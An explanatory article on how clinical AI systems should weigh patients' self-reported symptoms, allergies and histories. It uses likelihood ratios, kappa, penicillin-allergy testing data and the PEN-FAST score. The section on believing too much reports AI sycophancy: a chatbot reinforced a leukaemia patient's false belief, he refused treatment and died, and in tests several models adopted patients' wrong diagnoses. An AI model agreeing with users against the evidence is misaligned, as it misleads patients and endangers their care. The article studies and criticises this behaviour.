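# How clinical AI should weigh patients' self-reported beliefs and histories

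## What does it mean for a clinical AI to weigh what a patient says?

Much of medicine depends on what patients say about themselves. A *self-report* is anything a patient or carer states about symptoms, history, medicines, allergies or causes. AI systems now collect self-reports, reply to them and write them into health records. Some self-reports are accurate, others are partly or entirely wrong, and a system can seldom check them on the spot. Weighing a self-report means deciding how much it should change the estimate of what is wrong with the patient, and what the system should then advise, ask or record.

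A single message often mixes several kinds of statement. Suppose a 50-year-old woman writes to a health chatbot: "My chest has felt tight since last night. I think I'm allergic to penicillin, I had a clot years ago, and this is probably just anxiety."

| Her words | Kind of statement | What she may have observed | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My chest has felt tight since last night" | Symptom | A feeling of pressure, and when it began | Very little |
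| "I had a clot years ago" | Past event | A swollen leg, a scan, months of blood-thinning tablets | That the trouble was a clot, and that it is over |
| "I think I'm allergic to penicillin" | Allergy label | A rash during a course of tablets, or a parent's story of one | That penicillin caused the rash and would do so again |
| "this is … anxiety" | Self-diagnosis | Worry, a fast heartbeat, similar episodes before | That anxiety explains the tightness |
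| "probably just" | Judgement of severity | Discomfort that she can bear | That she is in no danger and can wait |

Two of these terms have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. An *allergy label* is an entry in a health record saying that a patient is allergic to a drug, whether or not anyone has tested for the allergy. The woman may be repeating an existing label, or her message may lead to a new one. A *self-diagnosis* is a patient's statement, unconfirmed by any clinician, that they have a particular condition.

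The last two columns separate *observation*, what the patient noticed, from *interpretation*, what the patient concludes from it. The patient is usually the best source for observations and often the only one, though memory can fail. Interpretations need medical knowledge, which the patient may lack or may have got from someone else. If a doctor diagnosed the clot from a scan, the patient is repeating a professional's conclusion when she says "I had a clot", and that should count for more than "this is anxiety", which appears to be her own idea.

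This distinction differs from the one between subjective and objective, though the two are easy to confuse. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tried a prompt that told models to distinguish subjective assertions from objective clinical facts. Taken literally, that instruction would class chest tightness as a subjective assertion, because only the patient can feel it. But chest tightness is an observation, and probably the most important one in the message.

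One part of the message can also affect how much weight another deserves. A past clot in a leg or lung makes another more likely, and a clot in the lung can cause tightness, breathlessness and fear, which a patient may well take for anxiety. So a vague remark about an old illness makes it less safe to accept the self-diagnosis that follows it. A statement's weight also depends on the question being answered. The penicillin allergy has almost no bearing on the chest symptoms, but it would matter a great deal if someone were about to prescribe an antibiotic.

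Real messages are shorter and at least as mixed. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) worked with two clinicians to develop a scheme for classifying what people write to chatbots about their health, then used a language model to apply it to 25,000 user messages from 11,000 real conversations. The scheme has separate codes for the principal concern, other symptoms, and duration or severity, and one message can have several codes. A message that begins "I feel dizzy, I have runny nose, I can't breathe" and ends by asking what is wrong gets three. The average message was 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and 55% of the conversations had only one turn, so those users never added anything they had left out of their first message.

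### Where AI systems meet such statements

Intake software takes a history before a clinician sees the patient. *DiagLink* (2026) describes a system in which a language model interviews the patient, keeps a running summary, and forms diagnostic hypotheses that the patient doesn't see, which it uses to choose further questions. The patient corrects the summary before submitting it, and a physician makes the diagnosis. A mistaken belief can still get into the summary, but the physician can question it.

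*Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) uses a five-step scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Advice that is less urgent than the case needs is *under-triage*, and advice that is more urgent is *over-triage*. For the woman with the tight chest, "probably just anxiety" suggests self-care, while the old clot suggests she needs much more urgent care.

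General chatbots do some of both jobs, usually with no clinician involved. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week brought health questions to ChatGPT in July, compared with over 230 million in January, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*.

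A chatbot user has no form to fill in and must guess what is relevant. Some participants in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) tried to recall what doctors usually asked them, such as when a symptom began, how often it came and how bad it felt, and used those questions as a checklist. But people can leave out relevant facts even when they have the whole case in writing. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to handle, most of them with a chatbot's help, and then read 30 of the chatbot conversations, chosen at random. In 16, the opening message held only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrow the answer before the chatbot has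 the facts.

When software drafts the record of a consultation, small changes of wording can cause harm. "I think I'm allergic to penicillin" can become "Allergies: penicillin", which omits both the doubt and who expressed it, so the next reader takes the allergy as fact. That reader may also be a program. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, announced agents that carry work across healthcare systems.

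### Treating a statement as a test

The measures medicine uses to weigh evidence from a blood test also apply to a patient's answer. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition who test positive or answer yes. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition who test negative or answer no. *Pre-test probability* is how likely the condition is before anyone considers the new evidence.

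The *likelihood ratio* ties these together. It is the probability of a given answer among people who have the condition, divided by the probability of the same answer among people who do not. For a yes, that is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). For a no, it is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. The ratio is the factor by which the answer multiplies the odds that the condition is present:

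post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

If a condition has a pre-test probability of 20% and a question about it has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% each, the likelihood ratio of a yes is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The pre-test odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 1, which is a probability of 50%. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 100 patients, 16 of the 20 with the condition say yes and so do 16 of the 80 without it, so half of those who say yes have the condition.

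When only 2% of the people asked have the condition, a yes to the same question still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but it raises the probability only to about 7.5%. The answer is as informative as before, yet most of the people who give it are now wrong. This is one reason a statement that would worry a specialist may be much less cause for concern when a member of the public types it into a chatbot.

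Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, illustrate likelihood ratios with smoking history, which a doctor ordinarily learns by asking. They measure it in pack years, the number of packs smoked per day times the number of years. Among patients with obstructive airway disease, 28.4% had smoked for 40 pack years or more, against 1.4% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is about 20, enough to raise a pre-test probability of 10% to 69%. A history of 20 to 40 pack years had a ratio of 1.01, which barely changes the odds, and never having smoked had a ratio of 0.76, which is weak evidence against the disease. The same question can therefore provide strong evidence or almost none, depending on the patient's answer. The ratio of 20 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 83, because only two of the 144 people without the disease had smoked that much.

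As a rough guide, *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* treats a likelihood ratio of 2 to 5 as a small increase in the likelihood of disease, 5 to 10 as moderate, and anything above 10 as large and often conclusive. The bands below 1 mirror these, with a ratio under 0.1 counting as strong evidence against disease. However, *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease* warns that likelihood ratios vary with the setting, earlier tests, and patient characteristics such as age and sex. A ratio from a clinic where a doctor asked the question in person may not hold for a remark that someone volunteers to a chatbot.

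In the worked example, a patient's "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the probability from 20% to about 6%. That applies only if someone asked the question. A patient who never mentions breathlessness has not denied it, so a system that treats the omission as a "no" is counting evidence it doesn't have.

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for much of what patients say, but the idea still helps in judging how much a statement should count. For "this is probably just anxiety", the ratio compares how often people with anxiety say this with how often people with a clot in the lung do. If frightened people with clots say it nearly as often, the ratio is close to 1 and the statement should hardly change the estimate, however sincerely the patient means it.

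### Comparing the patient with another source

Many studies have no perfect test for checking patients' histories, so they measure how well the histories agree with medical records. Raw percentages make this agreement look better than it is. If 50 out of 1,000 people report an illness, 50 have it on record, and 25 are in both groups, then patient and record agree for 950 people, or 95%. Almost all of that agreement comes from the 925 people who neither report the illness nor have it on record, while half of those with the illness on record did not report it.

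*Kappa* corrects for this. It measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the imaginary case, two unrelated sources, each with 5% positives, would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. McHugh's guide to kappa gives a real example in which human and automated inspection of laboratory samples agreed in 94.2% of cases, but kappa was only 0.555. On the usual scale, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. McHugh thinks this scale is too generous for health care and considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. McHugh also points out that kappa's estimate of chance agreement rests on doubtful assumptions and can make agreement look worse than it is, and therefore advises researchers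 to report both percent agreement and kappa.

Neither figure shows whether the patient or the record is wrong, and the record can be out of date. OpenAI warns users who connect their medical records to ChatGPT that a medicine may still be listed after they have stopped taking it. If a patient correctly says they no longer take a listed medicine, their answer lowers the kappa even though the error is in the record.

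### Believing too much and believing too little

A system can believe a patient's statement too much, treating its likelihood ratio as 20 when it is 2, or too little, treating an informative statement as if the ratio were 1. Clinicians make both mistakes even with formal tests. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* calculated the likelihood ratios implied by practitioners' estimates. For a positive exercise stress test, the median was 21, while the research supports 2.0 to 2.7. Starting from a probability of 20%, a ratio of 21 raises it to 84%, while the ratios from the research raise it to between 33% and 40%. For a negative mammogram, the median was 1.0, as if the result were uninformative, while the research supports 0.05 to 0.24.

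*Anchoring* is holding to an early piece of information and adjusting too little to later evidence. The anchor may be a patient's guess, a referral letter or the clinician's own first idea. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. Both can produce the same wrong answer, but repetition helps to tell them apart. A patient who states the same belief three times without adding new facts has supplied only one piece of evidence, so a model that first agrees on the third repetition is being sycophantic.

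*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia who, in 2025, came to believe through his conversations with an AI that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. Both beliefs were false, but he refused the treatment. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the AI. By the time the man agreed to treatment it was too late, and he died of the cancer. In the paper's tests of nine models, the patient's incorrect diagnosis became the model's leading one in 23.2% of conversations.

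Distrusting patients in general doesn't solve the problem, because it discards good evidence along with bad. A system that too readily accepts a reported penicillin allergy may steer a patient away from the best antibiotic because of a childhood rash, even though most people labeled allergic can tolerate the drug. But a system that dismisses these reports may expose a patient who is allergic to a dangerous reaction. A chatbot can also make both errors in a single reply. It might accept that the woman's tight chest is "just anxiety" but disregard her clot because no record confirms it, even though she is least reliable about the cause of her symptoms and may remember the clot well.

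## What does "I think I'm allergic to penicillin" tell a clinician?

About one patient in ten reports a penicillin allergy. Unlike most self-reports, a clinician can check this one by testing the patient's skin or by giving a dose of the drug and watching for a reaction. Between about 1% and almost 30% of patients who report the allergy turn out to have it, depending on the study. Much of that variation comes from differences in whom researchers tested and how, so no single figure applies to every such patient.

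### How often testing confirms the report

In a skin test, a clinician puts small amounts of penicillin derivatives into the skin and looks for a local reaction. The test detects IgE, the antibody that causes immediate reactions such as hives, wheezing and anaphylaxis (a rapid, life-threatening reaction). In a direct oral challenge, the patient skips the skin test and swallows a dose under observation.

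In 2001, Salkind, Cuddy and Foxworth, in *Is This Patient Allergic to Penicillin?*, reviewed 14 studies of skin testing and concluded that only 10% to 20% of people who report a penicillin allergy are allergic. *Allergy test outcomes in patients self-reported as having penicillin allergy* (2016) reports a higher share at a London hospital clinic, where tests confirmed an allergy in 24 of 84 referred patients (28.6%). Ouranos, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Positive Penicillin Allergy Testing in Hospitalized Adult Patients*, combined 46 studies and estimated much lower rates among hospital inpatients, with 3.15% testing positive on a skin test and 1.19% reacting to a direct oral challenge. The simple totals were higher, at 6.44% and 2.19%, and results varied considerably between studies.

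*Direct Oral Challenge for Penicillin Allergy* (Mitri, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, followed 5,121 inpatients with a reported penicillin allergy at 40 hospitals in eight countries. Of these, 1,573 (30.7%) took a direct oral challenge. Seventy-one of them reacted, and the other 1,502 (95.5%) were *delabelled*. Delabelling means removing an allergy label after assessment or testing shows that the patient tolerates the drug. Staff first assessed each patient's history with a smartphone app and considered only low-risk patients for a challenge, according to CIDRAP's *Studies support use of direct oral challenge for penicillin allergy delabeling*, so the 95.5% can't be read as the share of all penicillin allergy reports that are false. Another 913 patients lost their labels after assessment alone, as JUCM's *Does Your Patient Really Have Penicillin Allergy?* reports.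 The remaining 2,635, just over half of everyone assessed, neither lost the label nor reacted to a challenge, so the study doesn't show how many of them were allergic.

Selection probably worked the other way in London, since doctors tend to refer patients whose histories worry them. The London figure also depends on what counts as a penicillin allergy. Of the 24 patients with confirmed allergies, five were allergic to clavulanic acid, which manufacturers combine with amoxicillin in some tablets, and three to flucloxacillin, a specific penicillin. All eight tolerated amoxicillin. Excluding them lowers the confirmed share from 28.6% to 19%.

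A patient with a positive skin test may not react to penicillin. According to Salkind and colleagues, about 9% of people with a positive test but no history of allergy have an immediate reaction when they take the drug, compared with 50% to 70% of those with both. Skin tests also miss delayed rashes, which do not involve IgE. A negative result is more dependable. Of the 6,739 people in the reviewed studies who had a history of allergy and a negative skin test and then took penicillin, about 1.5% had an IgE-type reaction and none had anaphylaxis.

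Finally, penicillin allergy often fades. Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile*, cite evidence that 80% of people with an immediate penicillin allergy no longer have it after ten years. A patient who correctly remembers a reaction at 20 may therefore tolerate the drug at 50. Blood tests cannot establish whether a patient is still allergic. In *Positive serum specific IgE has a short half-life in patients with penicillin*, penicillin antibody levels halved in less than a year in about half the patients, but 63.6% of those who then took the drug did not tolerate it despite a negative antibody test.

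Official summaries can blur these distinctions. CDC's *Clinical Features of Penicillin Allergy* states that 10% of US patients report a penicillin allergy and that less than 1% of "those patients" are truly allergic, but later gives the figure as less than 1% of patients. If the later wording means all patients, up to one in ten of those who report an allergy could have one, which fits the test results much better. A chatbot that repeated the first wording could understate the risk about tenfold.

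### What a yes does to the odds

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires test results from both people who report an allergy and people who don't. Four of the studies that Salkind and colleagues reviewed tested both groups. The pooled likelihood ratio was 1.9 for a reported allergy (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.5) and 0.5 for no reported allergy (0.4 to 0.6). By the rough guide in the previous section, 1.9 is just below the threshold for a small increase in the probability of allergy.

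If 10% to 20% of patients who report a penicillin allergy are allergic, their post-test odds are 0.11 to 0.25. Dividing by the likelihood ratio of 1.9 gives pre-test odds of 0.058 to 0.13, or a pre-test probability of about 5.5% to 12%. That is implausibly high for ordinary patients if fewer than 1% of them are allergic.

The explanation lies in who took part. The last two columns below follow from each study's sensitivity, specificity and share of positive tests.

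| Setting and year | People tested | Positive skin test | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Reported an allergy | Positive among those reporting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatients, 1971 | 218 | 11.9% | 2.4 | 30% | 24% |
| Several centres, 1977 | 2,947 | 8.1% | 1.4 | 57% | 11% |
| Chronically ill patients at several centres, 1992 | 1,298 | 12.6% | 1.7 | 54% | 20% |
| Clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, 1993 | 5,063 | 2.5% | 2.9 | 16% | 7% |

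In the first three studies, between 30% and 57% of participants reported a penicillin allergy, several times the usual share. The sexual health clinic's patients were the most like those in an ordinary waiting room. Their pre-test probability was only 2.5%, but a reported allergy had a likelihood ratio of 2.9 because only 15% of the people with negative tests reported one, compared with 55% in the 1977 study. For a system that questions the general public, the 2001 figures probably set the pre-test probability too high and give a reported allergy too little weight, although these errors partly cancel out.

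At the same clinic, 57% of patients with positive skin tests had not reported an allergy, so a patient's report of no allergy is only modest reassurance. Most of these patients would probably have tolerated penicillin anyway, given the 9% figure above. A weakness of all four studies is that none made an independent, blind comparison of patients' histories with oral challenge results.

### Details that change the odds

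"I'm allergic" is an interpretation, and the observation behind it may have nothing to do with allergy. Salkind and colleagues mention patients whose "allergic reaction" was fever and yellow spots on the tonsils, which were signs of the infection the penicillin was meant to treat. Some patients remember no reaction and are relying only on what a parent told them. According to the CDC, other reasons patients believe they are allergic include rashes caused by viruses, allergies in relatives, and side effects such as diarrhoea.

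The symptoms a patient noticed are much more informative than the belief that they are allergic. In two of the studies in the 2001 review, skin tests were positive in 17% to 46% of people who described anaphylaxis, 12% to 16% of those who described hives, and 4% to 7% of those who described a maculopapular rash (flat or slightly raised red patches). In one study, 18% of people with a history of angioedema (swelling under the skin) tested positive. Among patients who did not know whether they were allergic, about 2% to 3% tested positive.

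A reaction soon after a dose suggests allergy more strongly than one that appears days later, and an old reaction is less worrying than a recent one. Salkind and colleagues consider an allergy highly probable in a patient who began wheezing an hour after a penicillin injection. They rule it out in a patient who had a rash on the fifth day of treatment but has since taken several courses of penicillin without trouble. The most useful single question may therefore be "Have you taken amoxicillin since then?", because a patient who has taken it has in effect already had an oral challenge.

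Knowing which drug the patient took also helps a clinician assess the reported allergy. In the London clinic, patients with a confirmed allergy were more likely to remember which drug had caused the reaction, and their reactions were more recent. The second finding may partly explain the first, because recent events are easier to remember. Knowing the drug can also change the conclusion, as it did for the patients who reacted to clavulanic acid but not to amoxicillin. A good history covers other medicines too. If someone takes penicillin for four days without trouble, then starts an ACE inhibitor (a blood pressure drug that can cause angioedema) and swells up on day seven, penicillin is not the obvious cause.

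Whether the reaction needed treatment is also informative, because treatment often means that a second observer, a doctor or nurse, saw the patient and thought the reaction serious enough to treat.

Even these details are imperfect when patients give them from memory. *Outcome of a de-labelling algorithm compared with results of penicillin (β-lactam) allergy* compared patients' answers to a set of questions with their allergy test results. One question asked about signs of a severe reaction, such as shortness of breath, loss of consciousness or blisters. Relying on the answers to that question would have correctly sent 78 of 88 allergic patients to another antibiotic, but also 70 of 171 patients who were not allergic. A report of these symptoms therefore makes an allergy more likely but doesn't confirm it.

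### The PEN-FAST score

Trubiano, Vogrin and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Validation of a Penicillin Allergy Clinical Decision Rule*, combined several of these details into a score called PEN-FAST. They studied 622 patients in Melbourne who had reported a penicillin allergy and then had allergy testing, and looked for the features of the history that best predicted a positive result. They then tested the score on 945 patients from Sydney, Perth and Nashville. PEN stands for a reported penicillin allergy, which a patient must have for the score to apply.

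| Letter | What the patient reports | Points |
|---|---|---|
| F | The reaction happened five years ago or less | 2 |
| A or S | Anaphylaxis or angioedema, or a severe cutaneous adverse reaction (a dangerous delayed skin reaction) | 2 |
| T | The reaction needed treatment | 1 |

The maximum score is 5, and a score below 3 counts as low risk. According to the review *Drug allergy*, the chance of a positive test is under 1% at a score of 0, about 5% at 1 or 2, about 20% at 3, and about 50% at 4 or 5.

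In the Melbourne group, 460 of the 622 patients scored below 3, and 17 of those 460 (3.7%) tested positive. The negative predictive value, the share of low-risk patients who test negative, was therefore 96.3%. The area under the curve was 0.805, meaning that a randomly chosen allergic patient would score higher than a randomly chosen non-allergic one about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Results in the other three cities were similar.

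Two cases from the 2001 review show how much the details of a reaction can change the estimated risk. An 18-year-old student had a red rash three years ago, halfway through a course of penicillin, and it cleared within days of stopping. He scores 2 for the recent date, which puts his risk at about 5%. A pregnant woman with syphilis remembers an itchy rash and trouble breathing four years ago. If the breathing trouble counts as anaphylaxis, she scores at least 4, for a risk of about 50%. Salkind and colleagues applied the general ratio of 1.9 to a 10% starting probability and got 17% for the same woman. That calculation uses her report of an allergy but ignores most of what she described. They still recommended a skin test, so her care might have been no different, but software that relied on the 17% could have treated her as a fairly routine case.

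The rule can miss many allergic patients despite its high negative predictive value. American Family Physician's *Patient-Oriented Evidence That Matters* reports a sensitivity between 70.4% and 87.5% in the three validation cohorts. At the lower figure, the rule classifies about three in ten allergic patients as low-risk. The negative predictive value stays high mainly because most people who report an allergy do not have one, and it would fall in a clinic where a larger share of them did.

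*Evaluating penicillin allergy clinical decision-making tools to enhance penicillin allergy delabeling* (Su, Belmont and colleagues, 2026) compared PEN-FAST with three other history-based rules in 58 patients, four of whom tested positive. PEN-FAST classed all four as high risk. A rule based on the timing and duration of a rash could be applied to only 25 patients, and it classed two allergic ones as low risk. Four positive tests are too few to establish which rule is best. But three of the four allergic patients had reacted at least 20 years earlier, so a rule based only on the time since the reaction would have missed them. One of the three had needed adrenaline for anaphylaxis more than 30 years before, and developed hives and itching within half an hour of taking a small dose of amoxicillin in the clinic.

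Many patients cannot answer the PEN-FAST questions. *Distribution of PEN-FAST scores across a large health system* describes how nurses at a group of Houston hospitals asked these questions of patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. Of the 13,121 patients with usable answers, 78.6% scored as low risk, and only 11.7% had reacted within the past five years. Another 3,145 patients had incomplete questionnaires, and 1,139 had "unknown" for every answer. Together, these two groups made up about a quarter of the total. Su and colleagues' version of PEN-FAST adds a point when the patient does not know whether the reaction needed treatment, which is a cautious way to handle missing information.

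### Giving low-risk patients a dose

PEN-FAST identifies people who can safely take a test, but it doesn't show that they have no allergy. Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge*, studied this use of the score in the PALACE trial, which recruited 382 adults with scores below 3 from six specialist centres in North America and Australia. Half went straight to an oral dose of penicillin, and the others had the standard skin test first. The aim was to find out whether skipping the skin test would raise the rate of immediate allergic reactions by 5 percentage points or more.

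Reaction rates were similar in the two groups. One of 187 patients in the direct group reacted within an hour, as did one of 190 in the skin-test group. Over the next five days, the direct group had nine more immune reactions and the skin-test group had ten, none of them serious. Most reactions came after the first hour, which also helps explain why confirmation rates vary, since a study that watches patients for an hour will find fewer allergies than one that follows them for a week.

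Most PALACE patients scored only 0 or 1, so the trial provides little evidence about those who score 2. Miller, in *Is there an alternative to penicillin skin testing for low-risk penicillin allergies?*, adds that the trial excluded people with a history of anaphylaxis and that most participants were white. A trial of 377 patients also can't rule out rare harm, because even with no serious events, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%. Larger samples are reassuring. In 112 observational studies cited in *How to Define and Manage Low-Risk Drug Allergy Labels*, allergists gave drug challenges to 26,595 patients, and 0.06% had severe reactions. In the eight-country hospital study, where non-allergists gave most of the challenges, six of the 1,573 patients (0.4%) had a serious adverse event, but none had anaphylaxis.

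Results in general practice are similar. *Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical care for primary care patients* (Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes ALABAMA, a randomised trial with patients from 51 UK practices. The Ineos Oxford Institute reports that 88% of the low-risk patients who were assessed and given a supervised challenge were not allergic.

Supervision partly explains these safe results. The CDC advises giving the challenge under observation, with rescue medicines at hand, and warns against it for anyone who has had a severe delayed reaction such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. A chatbot that calculates a score of 0 can reasonably suggest that the user ask about testing, but it should not suggest trying leftover amoxicillin at home.

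### The cost of a false label and of a missed allergy

Blumenthal and colleagues used UK general practice records to compare 64,141 adults with a newly recorded penicillin allergy with 237,258 similar adults who had taken penicillin and had no such record. Over about six years, those with a recorded allergy received macrolide antibiotics and clindamycin about four times as often, and fluoroquinolones twice as often. Their risk of acquiring MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, was 69% higher, and their risk of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, was 26% higher.

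In absolute terms, that was 49 extra cases of MRSA and 27 of *C. difficile* for every 100,000 people followed for a year. The risk to one person in one year is small, but labels are common and can last for decades. People with labels might differ from others in ways the records do not capture. Still, the researchers adjusted for other illnesses and earlier antibiotic use, and estimated that the substitute antibiotics accounted for 55% of the extra MRSA risk and 35% of the extra *C. difficile* risk. *A rapid literature review of the impact of penicillin allergy* found the link with MRSA in 11 of 13 studies.

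In the same records, doctors had marked 73.6% of the allergies as "likely" and another 14.5% as "certain", although Blumenthal and colleagues note that about 95% of people with reported penicillin allergies turn out to tolerate the drug when an allergist evaluates them. A quarter of the entries described an intolerance or another adverse effect instead of an allergy. Software that treats the certainty field as a probability would greatly overestimate the chance that a patient is allergic.

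Removing labels appears to change what doctors prescribe. Mitri and colleagues compared 892 patients who took the oral challenge with 960 who had only an assessment. Within 90 days, those who took the challenge were 13 times as likely to receive penicillin, and 27% less likely to receive antibiotics that the World Health Organization wants doctors to use sparingly. Hospitals chose who took the challenge according to their usual practice, so part of the difference may reflect which patients they chose.

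Ignoring a true allergy can harm a patient within minutes. Salkind and colleagues estimate that penicillin causes anaphylaxis in 4 to 15 of every 100,000 courses and death in one of every 50,000 to 100,000. Those rates are for patients in general, and the danger is much greater for someone with a convincing history, though clinicians disagree on how much greater. In a survey the review describes, experts estimated how many of 100 patients with convincing histories would react severely if given penicillin without a skin test. Their answers ranged from 5 to 90, with a median of 50. But Salkind and colleagues respond that at least half of patients with a history of an IgE-type reaction have negative skin tests, and that nearly all of those who test negative tolerate the drug.

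How much either mistake matters depends on the alternatives. If another antibiotic would work equally well for a minor infection, there is little harm in accepting the patient's word today and arranging a test later. For a staphylococcal infection of the heart valves, the usual substitute, vancomycin, is less effective than a penicillin. For syphilis in pregnancy, penicillin is still recommended even for women with a confirmed allergy, who are first desensitised so that they can temporarily tolerate it. The same self-report can therefore justify different actions, a problem covered more generally in the section on acting under uncertainty.

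### Software that sorts penicillin histories

The app in the eight-country study is probably the best-tested software of this kind, but its role was modest. It guided staff through a structured assessment, after which low-risk patients could take a dose under supervision. The good results came from that whole process, not just the app.

Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, review more ambitious tools. Some search hospital records for labelled patients who look low risk, and one such deep-learning system has worked in real time on the wards. Others read clinical notes to recover the date and type of a reaction when the allergy field contains only "rash". A neural network for predicting true allergy to penicillins and related antibiotics reached a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 86.1%, which gives likelihood ratios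 of about 6.4 for a positive prediction and 0.12 for a negative one. If a patient's chance of allergy is 5%, a positive prediction would raise it to about 25% and a negative one would lower it to about 0.6%. This would be a great improvement on the self-report alone, but Elkhalifa and colleagues warn that predictive models in this field have been developed on small datasets from single centres. Even PEN-FAST, a much simpler rule, had an area under the curve of only 0.66 in an Asian cohort.

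The evidence for language models is thinner. In their review, Elkhalifa and colleagues cite evaluations in which models identified clinical findings in notes with at least 90% accuracy and extracted data from synthetic records with over 98% accuracy. One prototype for refining allergy alerts did better than conventional alerts, also on synthetic patients. These evaluations tested how well models use information that is already written down, so they do not establish that a model can safely question a patient about a half-remembered rash and interpret the answers. Elkhalifa and colleagues propose combining a photograph of the reaction with a language model's summary of the record, but this design has not been tested in a prospective trial. They want every summary linked to the source record and a clinician's approval before any allergy entry changes.

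The review also notes that existing records label far too many people as allergic, so a model trained on them may be safe but of little use, while one trained to remove as many labels as possible may be dangerous. A small error in the review shows how easy it is to apply a risk figure to the wrong range of scores. It puts the rate of positive challenges in PEN-FAST's low-risk group (scores below 3) below 1%, but Trubiano and colleagues found 3.7% positive tests in that group. The lower figure fits only patients who score 0, so a developer who applied it to everyone below 3 would understate the risk several times over.

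Some patients still report a penicillin allergy after testing negative. Ouranos and colleagues found that 1,188 of 1,310 inpatients with negative tests had their labels removed, so about 9% kept them. In the study by Su and colleagues, five of the 54 patients with negative tests were still avoiding penicillin when the researchers phoned them, although they said they had understood their post-test instructions. If an intake system asks only "Do you have any allergies?", people who have already passed an oral challenge may answer "penicillin", and the system could restore a label that a clinic had removed. It should also ask whether the patient has been tested for the allergy and what the result was.

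## How accurate are the medical histories that patients give?

Most of a patient's history cannot be tested directly, as a penicillin allergy can, so researchers compare it with medical records. Patients' reports usually match the records for diabetes and high blood pressure, but often differ from them for arthritis, lung disease and depression. Patients' mistakes cause some of the differences, but so do incomplete records, poor explanations from doctors and badly worded questions.

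### Agreement by condition

Sridharan, Berdeprado and colleagues asked 282 people at an English dialysis unit which illnesses they had, then checked the answers against the unit's database (*A self-report comorbidity questionnaire for haemodialysis patients*, 2014). Eze-Nliam, Cain and colleagues compared questionnaires with admission notes for 62 people with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) in a Baltimore hospital (*Discrepancies between the medical record and the reports of patients*, 2012). Sheriffdeen, Millar and colleagues studied 121 Australian men who had had surgery for prostate cancer (*(Dis)concordance of comorbidity data and cancer status*, 2020).

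Two other studies are much larger. Wu, Lai and colleagues (2014), in *Concordance between Patient Self-Reports and Claims Data*, compared interviews with 15,574 people in Taiwan with a year of their insurance claims. Carey, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of health measures between survey self-reports and electronic health records*, compared survey answers from 116,288 former service members with their Veterans Health Administration records. The participants came from the Millennium Cohort, a long-running study of US military personnel.

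The table gives kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. The veterans' kappas were calculated from the counts that Carey and colleagues published. A dash means the study has no comparable figure.

| Condition | Dialysis patients | Coronary patients | Prostate cancer patients | Taiwan residents | US veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| High blood pressure | – | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
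| Cancer | 0.72 | – | 0 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Stroke | 0.34 | 0.76 | – | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Heart disease | 0.62 | 0.31 (heart attack) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.29 (coronary heart disease) |
| Lung disease | 0.34 | 0.82 (emphysema) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.12 (emphysema) |
| Arthritis | 0.35 | – | 0.12 (osteoarthritis) | 0.28 | 0.09 (rheumatoid) |
| Depression | 0.29 | – | 0.30 | 0.21 (any psychiatric disorder) | 0.35 |

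Diabetes has the highest kappa in every group except the veterans. The surprisingly high figure for emphysema among the coronary patients is based on only seven people who had the disease according to either source. Many of the low figures are also imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for lung disease in the dialysis unit is 0.10 to 0.58.

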